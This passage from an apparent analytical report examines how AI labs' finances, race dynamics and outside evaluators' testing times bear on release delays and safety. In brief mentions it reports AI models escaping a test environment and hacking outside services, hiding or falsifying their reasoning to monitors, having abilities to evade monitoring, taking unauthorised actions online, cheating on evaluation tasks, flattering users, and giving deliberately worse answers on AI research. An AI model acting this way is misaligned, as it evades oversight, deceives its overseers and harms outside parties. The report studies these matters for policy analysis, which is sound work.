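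Anthropic found a cheaper solution than those in the game. It sold Fable 5 without the hacking abilities and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners, which ended most of the commercial delay after about two months and left defenders with their head start. Before the public had access to Mythos Preview, Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6. The split release depends on the safeguards in the public version, because attackers who can get round them have the full model.

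### OpenAI's pause on Astra

OpenAI's delay of Astra went further than a restricted release because it also interrupted training. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and four other services. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

Astra wasn't involved in the break-in, but on 7 August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements. A White House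 official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed the two-week pause and said its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating and said the model's safeguards were now good enough for release. Astra went to a limited group of organisations on 3 September and to paying ChatGPT users over the following days. Initially, only a small group of testers had access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

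OpenAI's stated reasons were all about safety, and its actions fit them. A lab that was only short of compute to serve its models would have no reason to rebuild the security of its training systems. The pause probably had a commercial benefit too. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without it (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Several senior safety staff had already left.

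*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026 averages about $1.9 billion every two weeks. The two-week pause in training must have cost much less than that, because other research and work on customers' products continued, as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports. The new monitoring adds a permanent cost, since it uses about 20 per cent as much compute as the work it monitors.

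OpenAI hadn't announced a release date for Astra, so the length of its delay is also unclear. If the whole period from 7 August to 3 September counts as delay, Zhang and colleagues' rates imply that OpenAI lost about $230 million of sales, or around 2 per cent of its revenue for the quarter. A twelve-week delay would be about three times as long but cost about eight times as much, because few customers leave in the first weeks.

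A loss of 2 per cent would not be noticeable in OpenAI's strong third-quarter results, which price cuts also helped. In early November the company raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). That valuation was almost 50 per cent higher than in March.

OpenAI first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than the $1.25 trillion it received, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) attributes investors' hesitation to the company's losses, which reached $13.5 billion in the third quarter. The Astra pause is also unlikely to have caused the postponement of OpenAI's stock-market listing, because a postponement to 2027 had already been reported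 in July, before OpenAI announced the pause.

The pause therefore did no visible financial harm, but it was so short that it is weak evidence that labs can afford to wait. OpenAI could have paid for a longer one. It says it held more than $130 billion in cash at the end of September, according to *오픈AI, 11월 기준 연환산 매출 내부 목표보다 20% 낮아* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. That is about as much as Anthropic had, so despite its losses OpenAI wouldn't have needed new investors to get through a delay of a few months.

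### Models that stay inside the lab

While OpenAI was pausing part of its training, Anthropic was using a model it had no plans to sell. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August described this model, "Model 2", which seemed more powerful than Mythos 5. Staff used both models "heavily" for programming, agentic tasks and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, so Model 2 isn't an example of a lab giving up a launch for safety.

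The labs slowed different things in these three cases:

| Model | What customers could get | What happened to development | Reason the lab gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Access for chosen partners only | Anthropic announced no pause | A large increase in capabilities |
| Model 2 | Nothing | It continued, with help from Model 2 | The model was exploratory |
| Astra | A later release, with limited hacking abilities | OpenAI paused part of it, and restarted its largest run on 28 August | Possible "Critical" cyber capability, and weak security in training |

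A lab can therefore slow its releases without slowing the development of new models. Development might even speed up if the lab moves chips from serving customers to research. Rivals and the public would see fewer launches and could easily mistake that for restraint.

Using a model internally is rarely a reason to keep it from customers, though, because a lab can usually use a model and sell it at the same time. Anthropic spent about $4.5 billion on research compute every twelve weeks in the first half of 2026. If an internal model made that research 10 per cent more productive, the gain would be worth roughly $450 million, while a twelve-week delay would lose about $3.2 billion in sales. The model would need to make research about 70 per cent more productive to cover that loss. Even then, the lab would gain more by also selling the model, provided it had enough chips to do both.

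The same finances favour delaying or restricting a release when it would help rivals catch up. Rivals can train their own models on a released model's answers (*distillation*) or use that model in their AI research. Anthropic has partly solved this problem. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 refuses requests connected with distillation and gives worse answers to questions about building cutting-edge AI.

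By November some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to stop public releases of the strongest models altogether. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that both labs had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or gave a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the problems were fixable. Several employees said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

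The companies didn't deny the account in their replies. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us". For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security.

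The sources are anonymous, but their number and the companies' replies make it credible that the debate was happening. This evidence doesn't show that either lab had decided to withhold a particular model. Anthropic's point about internal use is right whatever the company's motives, because the models that hacked Hugging Face were also running inside a lab.

A lab can also earn revenue from a model it keeps internal. According to Mills, some people propose that labs keep frontier models to themselves and give outsiders access through products for business, science and mathematics. If these products earned enough, a lab could finance its next model without releasing the current one. That would remove much of the pressure to release, but it would also let development continue at full speed with fewer outsiders able to test the models.

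### What customers reward

A lab might also wait because it fears losing customers after an accident. Most of Anthropic's customers can leave at short notice. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning in the company's prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could lead some customers to delay or cancel purchases. A serious accident could have the same effect.

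If an accident cost Anthropic a fifth of its revenue for a year, it would lose about $13.6 billion at its third-quarter rate. A twelve-week delay costing $3.2 billion would pay for itself only if it made the accident at least 24 percentage points less likely. Few delays would reduce the risk that much, but a two-week delay to fix a known fault easily could.

How much customers care about an accident probably depends on who gets hurt. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that harm a company's own customers from those that harm outsiders. Customers avoid products that hurt them, so competition can reward a company for preventing the first kind. They have much less reason to pay extra to protect strangers. Trout adds that competition can discourage safety research when the research is expensive and rivals can copy the results. He works for a company that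 insures AI risks, so he has an interest in finding gaps that insurance could fill, but the distinction between harm to customers and harm to outsiders is standard in economics.

OpenAI's second half of 2026 is consistent with the idea that a disappointing release can hurt revenue more than a security incident. Its models broke into other companies' systems in July, and its revenue still grew by nearly 50 per cent that quarter. GPT-6.2 then disappointed customers, and revenue stopped growing for two months. Forlini (2026) links the two in her headline, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. The comparison is rough, because Astra and lower prices lifted third-quarter revenue, and customers might have reacted differently if the break-in had exposed their own data.

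Customers can push a lab towards weaker safeguards because they notice refusals but hardly ever see the attacks that safeguards prevent. They complained that Anthropic's Fable and Mythos refused too many legitimate requests. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the updated versions in September intervened in 85 per cent fewer medical and biology questions. Some of the earlier refusals were probably mistakes, so fewer interventions needn't mean less safety.

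Legal liability should make up for some of this, because a court can order a lab to compensate outsiders. Liability works only until the lab runs out of money. The table compares two accidents for a lab worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value when it went public. The damage figures and probabilities are invented, and the example assumes that courts award full compensation and that a twelve-week delay removes all the risk.

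| | Large accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | $100bn | $15tn |
| Chance of it happening without the delay | 5% | 0.1% |
| Average loss to everyone | $5bn | $15bn |
| Average loss to the lab's shareholders | $5bn | $1.5bn |
| Cost of the delay | $3.2bn | $3.2bn |
| Do shareholders gain from waiting? | Yes | No |

The catastrophe is three times as bad on average, but it gives shareholders less reason to wait because they can't lose more than the lab is worth. Economists call a company in this position *judgment-proof*. Insurance wouldn't cover the difference, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. For the large accident, a lack of insurance strengthens the case for waiting, since the lab would pay the whole $100 billion itself.

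A lab's other bills also affect how much care it takes. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company's owners want it to survive because they would lose its future profits if it failed. The company may take more care than is efficient if the main threat to it is a ruinous accident, but it takes too little if the main threat is poor sales, because money spent on safety brings bankruptcy closer. At the end of 2026 Anthropic had plenty of cash, so an accident was the greater danger to its survival. Weak sales could become the greater danger from late 2027, when its compute bills rise.

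## What formal models of competition say about speed

A lab deciding how much care to take has to guess what its rivals will do, while they guess what it will do. Economists study this problem with *race models*, in which competitors can give up some safety for speed to win a prize. These models can show whether competition alone would make a sensible manager hurry, but not whether it has done so at any particular lab, because their inputs are assumptions. Most also describe how fast labs develop AI rather than when they release it, and a lab can hold back a product while its research continues.

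### A race for a single prize

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's chosen safety level is the probability that its AI works safely. If the AI fails, every team gets nothing. If it works, the winner takes the prize, and the other teams' payoffs are lower the greater their *enmity*, meaning how much they dislike losing to a rival.

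Suppose losers get nothing, and everyone knows the leading team is 0.2 ahead in capability. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2, where the runner-up can't win even with no precautions at all. The leader still wins, but with an 80 per cent chance of disaster. If losers kept half the value of a safe AI, the runner-up would gain less by undercutting, and the leader could choose 0.4.

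Extra teams make this worse because the gap between the best two tends to be smaller. Suppose again that losers get nothing and that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. When every team knows every capability, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. When no team knows any capability, including its own, the figures are 50 and 80 per cent. Information raises the risk because a team that can't see the gap doesn't know whether a small cut in safety would change who wins. *Racing to the precipice* describes this result as surprising.

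This winner-takes-all race is closer to the one described in Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck than to the AI market that has developed since. The model also fixes each team's resources, so no team can earn more money during the race. Money does help decide who starts ahead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on the model, defines capability as how quickly a firm could develop AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions.

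### Three labs dividing their compute

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three identical labs that each choose how to divide their compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The race covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, a lab gives 45 per cent of its compute to customers, 50 per cent to capability research and 5 per cent to safety, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months. Safety always gets 5 per cent, so any compute a lab takes from capability research goes to customers.

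With Gan's numbers, a lab that puts *x* per cent of its compute into capability research finishes after *T* months, where:

2<sup>T/12</sup> = 1 + 1.83 × √(50/x)

With a 50 per cent share, the lab finishes in 18 months. Halving the share to 25 per cent delays the finish by only about four months, for two reasons. Research has diminishing returns, so four times the compute only doubles its speed. The lab's stock of compute also doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages.

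Delay can make development safer because safety research builds up knowledge that protects every later model. A year of this research at the 5 per cent share cuts the danger at any later level of capability by almost two thirds. But delay also means spending longer with each dangerous model. Gan combines the two effects in the *value of a month*, which is the fall in cumulative hazard from finishing one month later. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a catastrophe probability of 1 − e<sup>−H</sup>. At full speed the value of a month is 0.083, which would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73.

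A lab slows down as long as the value of another month exceeds what the month costs it. Gan calls this cost the hurdle, and divides it into three parts:

- **Discounting** adds 0.25 per cent a month, because money that arrives later is worth less.
- **Shared hazard** adds 0.5 per cent. A catastrophe at one lab ruins all three, but each lab counts only its own loss, a third of the total, when it decides how fast to go.
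- **The contest** adds 7.5 per cent. A lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning the commercial prize, instead of one third.

Gan then removes the last two parts, separately and together. Removing both is equivalent to imposing a rule that sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff. The 37-month figure in the table is calculated from the arrival formula, and the other figures are Gan's.

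| | Hurdle per month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Finishing early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 63 of the 69 percentage points between racing and the common rule, or 91 per cent of the gap. Removing it after the shared hazard closes only 39 per cent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much relative weight to everything it gains from speed, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 per cent of the gap.

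In a lower-risk version, where racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the average falls to 44 per cent, and the shared risk matters more than the competition.

### How much the assumptions decide

The 18 months is an assumption that Gan took, along with the 75 per cent risk, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper that uses the same scenario, describes these inputs as the group's judgments rather than estimates.

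Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their compute into capability research, then set the contest's decisiveness to produce that choice. If real labs hurry for reasons the model leaves out, such as investors' expectations, a need for revenue, or a belief that the danger is small, this method would count those reasons as competition for the prize, so the 65 per cent can't be read as a measurement of rivalry.

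The contest's strength has a large effect on the race. If a head start mattered half as much, the labs would spend 8 per cent of their compute on capability research and take 29 months to finish. If it mattered twice as much, they would spend 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and finish in under 15 months. The choice of 50 per cent as the target matters less. With a target of 25 or 75 per cent, the contest still accounts for 90 to 92 per cent of the gap when it is removed first.

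The result also depends on a fairly high risk of catastrophe. Below about 12 per cent, discounting and shared hazard alone would push labs past the 50 per cent share, so the contest isn't needed to explain why they pass it. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but argues that the model's figure should be higher because it applies only to a world where a full-speed takeoff happens. That is a fair reply, but someone who accepts a takeoff and still puts the risk at 10 per cent has no reason to accept the split.

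The 69-month figure is the least realistic. It requires labs to stop nearly all capability research for years, and the model's only penalty for waiting is a 0.25 per cent monthly discount. If the common rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the takeoff period would last 30 months and the probability of catastrophe would be 47 per cent, still far below 75 per cent.

### Putting the revenue back

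In Gan's model, labs serve customers, but revenue doesn't enter their payoff, and their compute doubles every six months regardless of sales. The model therefore omits the compute and capital loop. Adding it could strengthen or weaken the case that competition speeds labs up.

The case would be stronger if customers pay mainly for the best model, as the OpenRouter data suggest. A lab that halved its research would then fall behind, sell less and order fewer chips. If its compute doubled every nine months instead of every six, the arrival formula would give a finish after 26 months rather than 22. The leader would buy more compute with its extra revenue, so a head start would grow by itself and the contest would become more decisive.

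The loop would weaken the case for speed if a lab had customers waiting and too few chips to serve them. Halving research would free compute for those customers, and the extra sales could pay for faster expansion. If compute then doubled every five months, the lab would finish after about 20 months, only two months later than at full speed. Revenue would also give the lab a reason to keep chips away from capability research, and the lab would have current profits to lose in a catastrophe.

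Both conditions applied to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, when it was short of compute and losing ground to OpenAI's models. The first effect probably matters more the longer a delay lasts, because a lab can sell extra capacity on an ageing model only until rivals have a clearly better one.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* assumes that a lab's compute grows automatically, which also makes a delay look easy to make up. Compute quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute instead of half. A lab that relies on new models to bring in money from investors and customers might not have those extra chips if it waited.

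Another companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), includes customers and examines whether compute for extra safety research should come from them or from capability research. In the model, taking it from customers, mostly early in the takeoff period, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent and reduces the services customers receive during that period by 11.5 per cent. But the paper models one regulated lab, uses a deadline in place of rivals, and treats customers only as people who lose a service. The lab's compute keeps growing at the same rate even when it has less to sell.

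### When only one lab holds back

Gan also works out what happens if one of the three labs restrains itself and the others respond.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe, one lab restrained | Catastrophe, same share for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

One lab acting alone achieves between 27 and 30 per cent of what the same restraint would achieve if all three labs adopted it, mostly because its own work becomes safer. With the near-complete halt in the last row, the probability of catastrophe would fall to about 61 per cent even if the rivals didn't respond. Their response lowers it by another four points, and by the arrival formula they finish in about 20 months instead of 18.

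*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers a more hopeful model of restraint, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. UChicago Harris (2026), the public-policy school where two of the paper's three authors work, explains that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

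In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one lab can lead its rivals to speed up. The slowdown improves the rivals' chances of winning. This gives them more to lose from a catastrophe, which favours caution, but an extra month's lead also raises their odds by more than it did before. With three labs, caution prevails only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would keep without winning it. In Gan's main scenario, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so rivals don't react to a small change. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so the models can't settle whether a pause by one lab would lead the others to slow down or speed up.

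### When rivals can see and respond

The labs in Gan's model choose a research share once and keep it. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, anywhere from a complete pause to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and institutions, rises at a constant fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. A disaster could end both firms' profits at any time while the more advanced firm is above the threshold, but there is no danger while it is at or below it.

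A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. The outcome depends on the danger the firms would face if they raced from the threshold, expressed as a constant rate:

- If the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Even if both could agree to keep to the threshold, they would earn more by racing.
- If it lies between that and (1 − g)α, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.
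- If it is above (1 − g)α, racing at all times stops being an equilibrium, because a firm gains by slowing for a while even against a rival that never does.

The middle range is the most interesting for AI labs because both firms would prefer pacing but may be unable to reach it. In one example, a leader facing a rival that always races would earn 0.3448 by racing too and 0.3396 by slowing until the rival caught up. This 1.5 per cent difference is enough to keep the race going. Faster progress on safety lowers both cutoffs, so pacing becomes possible at lower levels of danger.

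Firms in this model earn profits during the race, but profits don't make them faster, because rich and poor firms have the same maximum speed. The model therefore also leaves out the loop. When Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, a firm can race in secret and build a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may last if the lag is short but not if it is long. A lab that delays a release for safety while developing at full speed could thus make its rivals less willing to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators report on internal models, which would reduce the problem.

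This conflicts with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams choose only once, so a team that knows the gap can work out exactly how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so sprinting ahead in secret is less attractive if rivals will find out. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the repeated version is closer to their situation. Gan considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately, in which case none could get ahead and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would withhold some findings, and foreign rivals would read the ones they published.

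### More rivals and cheaper compute

In most of the models, more competitors mean more danger. In Gan's main version, two labs take about 28 months with a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four take under 15 months with an 81 per cent chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote a larger share of it to speed. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even when reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that this happens because a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

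The same model gives the most direct hint about the loop's effects, because the loop increases each lab's resources. In the model, more resources per firm always bring the finish forward, but their effect on the risk of disaster reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few competitors, more resources can make the outcome safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed. On this account, a loop that enriched a few labs would speed up AI without necessarily making it more dangerous. If the loop also attracted many new entrants, it would probably increase both the speed and the danger.

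*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models how the price of compute affects safety. In the model, cheaper compute lowers safety if more powerful systems take enough extra effort to make safe. But a large enough subsidy to a single developer can raise safety to any level, because that developer can afford both to win the race and to be careful.

Supplier financing works as a subsidy of this kind, but suppliers have given it to several competing labs. That is closer to making compute cheaper for every lab, the case in which safety can fall.

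### A race in the laboratory

All these models assume that labs calculate their best response correctly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) observed how people behaved in a simple race. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed decisions by 338 of them, in 172 pairs.

Each participant ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round. Safe moved the company one step forward, and Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The company with the most steps won a bonus worth £2. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For someone who had always played Unsafe, the chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending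 on the group.

The experiment didn't support the hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. After the opening round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and 56.4 per cent of the time when it was 90 per cent. Their general appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices either. The researchers later added a group with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time. The difference from the other groups was small to moderate (about a third of a standard deviation) and only just statistically significant.

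The study's headline finding, that participants tended to imitate their opponents, comes from exploratory analysis. In a model that also controlled for a participant's opening move, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 70 per cent. The effect was smaller, and no longer significant at the 5 per cent level, in the preregistered type of analysis, which gives each pair its own baseline. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect pairs in which both people were inclined to take risks from the start.

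The evidence on falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34 per cent. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was no longer significant when the researchers left out the opening move. In simpler versions of the analysis, players who were ahead were instead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

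Online participants playing for £2 are also very different from executives with boards, lawyers and billions of dollars at stake. A setback in the game hurt only the winner, whereas a catastrophe in the models ruins everyone. The experiment also had no group that developed its technology without a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the higher pay for Unsafe.

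## What the record shows about testing time and hurried launches

A lab whose need for money cuts into its testing might release a model sooner after finishing it, give outside evaluators fewer days with it, drop some tests, or finish testing after the launch. Competition alone could cause all of these, so it also matters when the rushing happens and at which companies. If the need for money is a cause, testing should be most rushed when a lab is about to raise more, and less rushed at companies that can fund AI from other profits.

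### How long outside evaluators get

Labs rarely disclose when they finished a model, which rules out the most direct measure of testing time. They sometimes disclose how long outside evaluators had to test a model. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these disclosures with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked them. Most concern testing by METR, a non-profit that measures how much models can do without human help, or the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

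| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time with the model before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or "three weeks" in METR's account |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | less than a week |
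| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

In half of these cases the evaluators had a week or less. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Only GPT-5 met that standard, counting from METR's first access to the launch, though METR's actual work on it took three weeks.

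*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious problems, because they usually have no time to design new tests or rerun the ones that failed. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had the same problem with Claude Opus 4.6. It received its first version 12 days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop.

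AISI also had limited time with GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI didn't finish testing how these abilities would work when Astra acted as an agent. OpenAI was willing to wait for some things, having just held up part of Astra's development over security, but it launched the model before this important outside test was finished.

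By the estimate for Astra, a single four-week delay would cost OpenAI only about 2 per cent of a quarter's revenue. Testing every model for longer would cost more, because the lab would always be that much further behind. At the rates Zhang and colleagues found on OpenRouter, adding three weeks each time would cut its market share by about 15 per cent (3 × 0.056 = 0.168 log points). Ordinary customers switch more slowly, so the real loss would be smaller, but it still gives labs a commercial reason to keep routine testing short even when they can easily afford one long delay.

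Outside evaluators' testing time has risen and fallen rather than declined steadily. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days for o1-preview to 4 weeks for GPT-5, then fell to 2 weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from just under a week or 8 days in late 2025 to 3 working days in February 2026.

In September 2026 Anthropic didn't let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, which ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes as a first. Haste is only one possible reason. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that only selected US organisations could use the model. Agents had also taken unauthorised actions on the real internet during AISI's tests of Mythos 5, and Anthropic had paused some outside cyber evaluations afterwards.

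Funding rounds don't line up neatly with testing time either. OpenAI gave METR one week with GPT-4.5 shortly before announcing a $40 billion round in April 2025, and four weeks with GPT-5 a few months after the announcement. OpenAI raised another $122 billion in March 2026, but SecureBio, which studies biological risks, got only 8 days with GPT-5.5 in April. The first two cases would fit a lab that hurries until it has raised money, but the third would not. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because GPT-5 was a bigger release than GPT-4.5 and SecureBio runs different tests from METR.

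The data have large gaps. Many models had outside tests of undisclosed length, and the list has no duration for GPT-5.2 or any Meta model. Its only Google entry is from early 2024. It also excludes the labs' own testing, which may last much longer.

More testing time wouldn't solve every problem. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's unfiltered reasoning and to a version without the usual safeguards. It tried to estimate the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. It also notes that OpenAI had to approve the report before publication and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review changed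 none of its conclusions, but under such terms an evaluator who felt rushed might not be free to publish the details.

### How often the labs release

After GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, OpenAI released at least six more flagships, ending with Astra on 3 September 2026, an average of one every 65 days. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and Fable 5 by 9 June 2026, an average of one every 51 days. Anthropic's count excludes Mythos Preview, which the public couldn't use.

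An evaluator that tested these models one at a time, for four weeks each, would spend 43 per cent of the year on OpenAI's and 55 per cent on Anthropic's. It would have almost no time for models from Google, Meta or xAI unless it hired enough people to test several at once. The shortage of testing time may therefore come partly from a shortage of testers.

Counting only named models also understates how often customers get something new. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in the year after its launch. It began to withdraw one of them on 28 April 2025 because the model had become too eager to flatter users. OpenAI admitted that it hadn't caught the problem beforehand.

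Frequent releases don't prove that each one got less testing. OpenAI executives said in December 2025 that the company develops several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). A lab with overlapping projects can launch every two months and still spend six months on each model.

### GPT-4o, May 2024

The best-documented case of hurried testing is GPT-4o. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some of OpenAI's safety staff had felt pressed to speed through their tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The launch was the first big chance to apply OpenAI's new procedure for catching catastrophic risks, and the testers squeezed the evaluations into one week. Three people who spoke anonymously said OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and one of them said, "We basically failed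 at the process."

OpenAI disputed the conclusion but not the one-week timetable. A member of the testing team told the Post that a week had been enough, though the timing was "squeezed" and the team was rethinking its approach. The team had done trial runs for several weeks and booked evaluators in different cities. A spokesperson said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future. Because both sides agree that testing took a week, that fact is much better established than most claims about rushed testing.

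OpenAI's leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback plan was a sensible precaution, but it also let OpenAI keep its launch date whatever the tests found.

Some testing of GPT-4o continued after its release on 13 May. Outside testers had access from early March until late June, about six weeks after the release, and METR dated its report 7 August. OpenAI held back some multimedia features while it did more safety work, so some of the later testing may have covered features that customers didn't yet have.

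None of the people quoted blamed an investor or a particular rival. Jan Leike, who resigned as a head of OpenAI's long-term safety team days after the GPT-4o launch, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, described safety work being rushed to meet a shipping date. Google's annual developer conference opened the day after the launch, so OpenAI may have chosen the date with Google in mind, but that is a guess.

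### Days instead of months, April 2025

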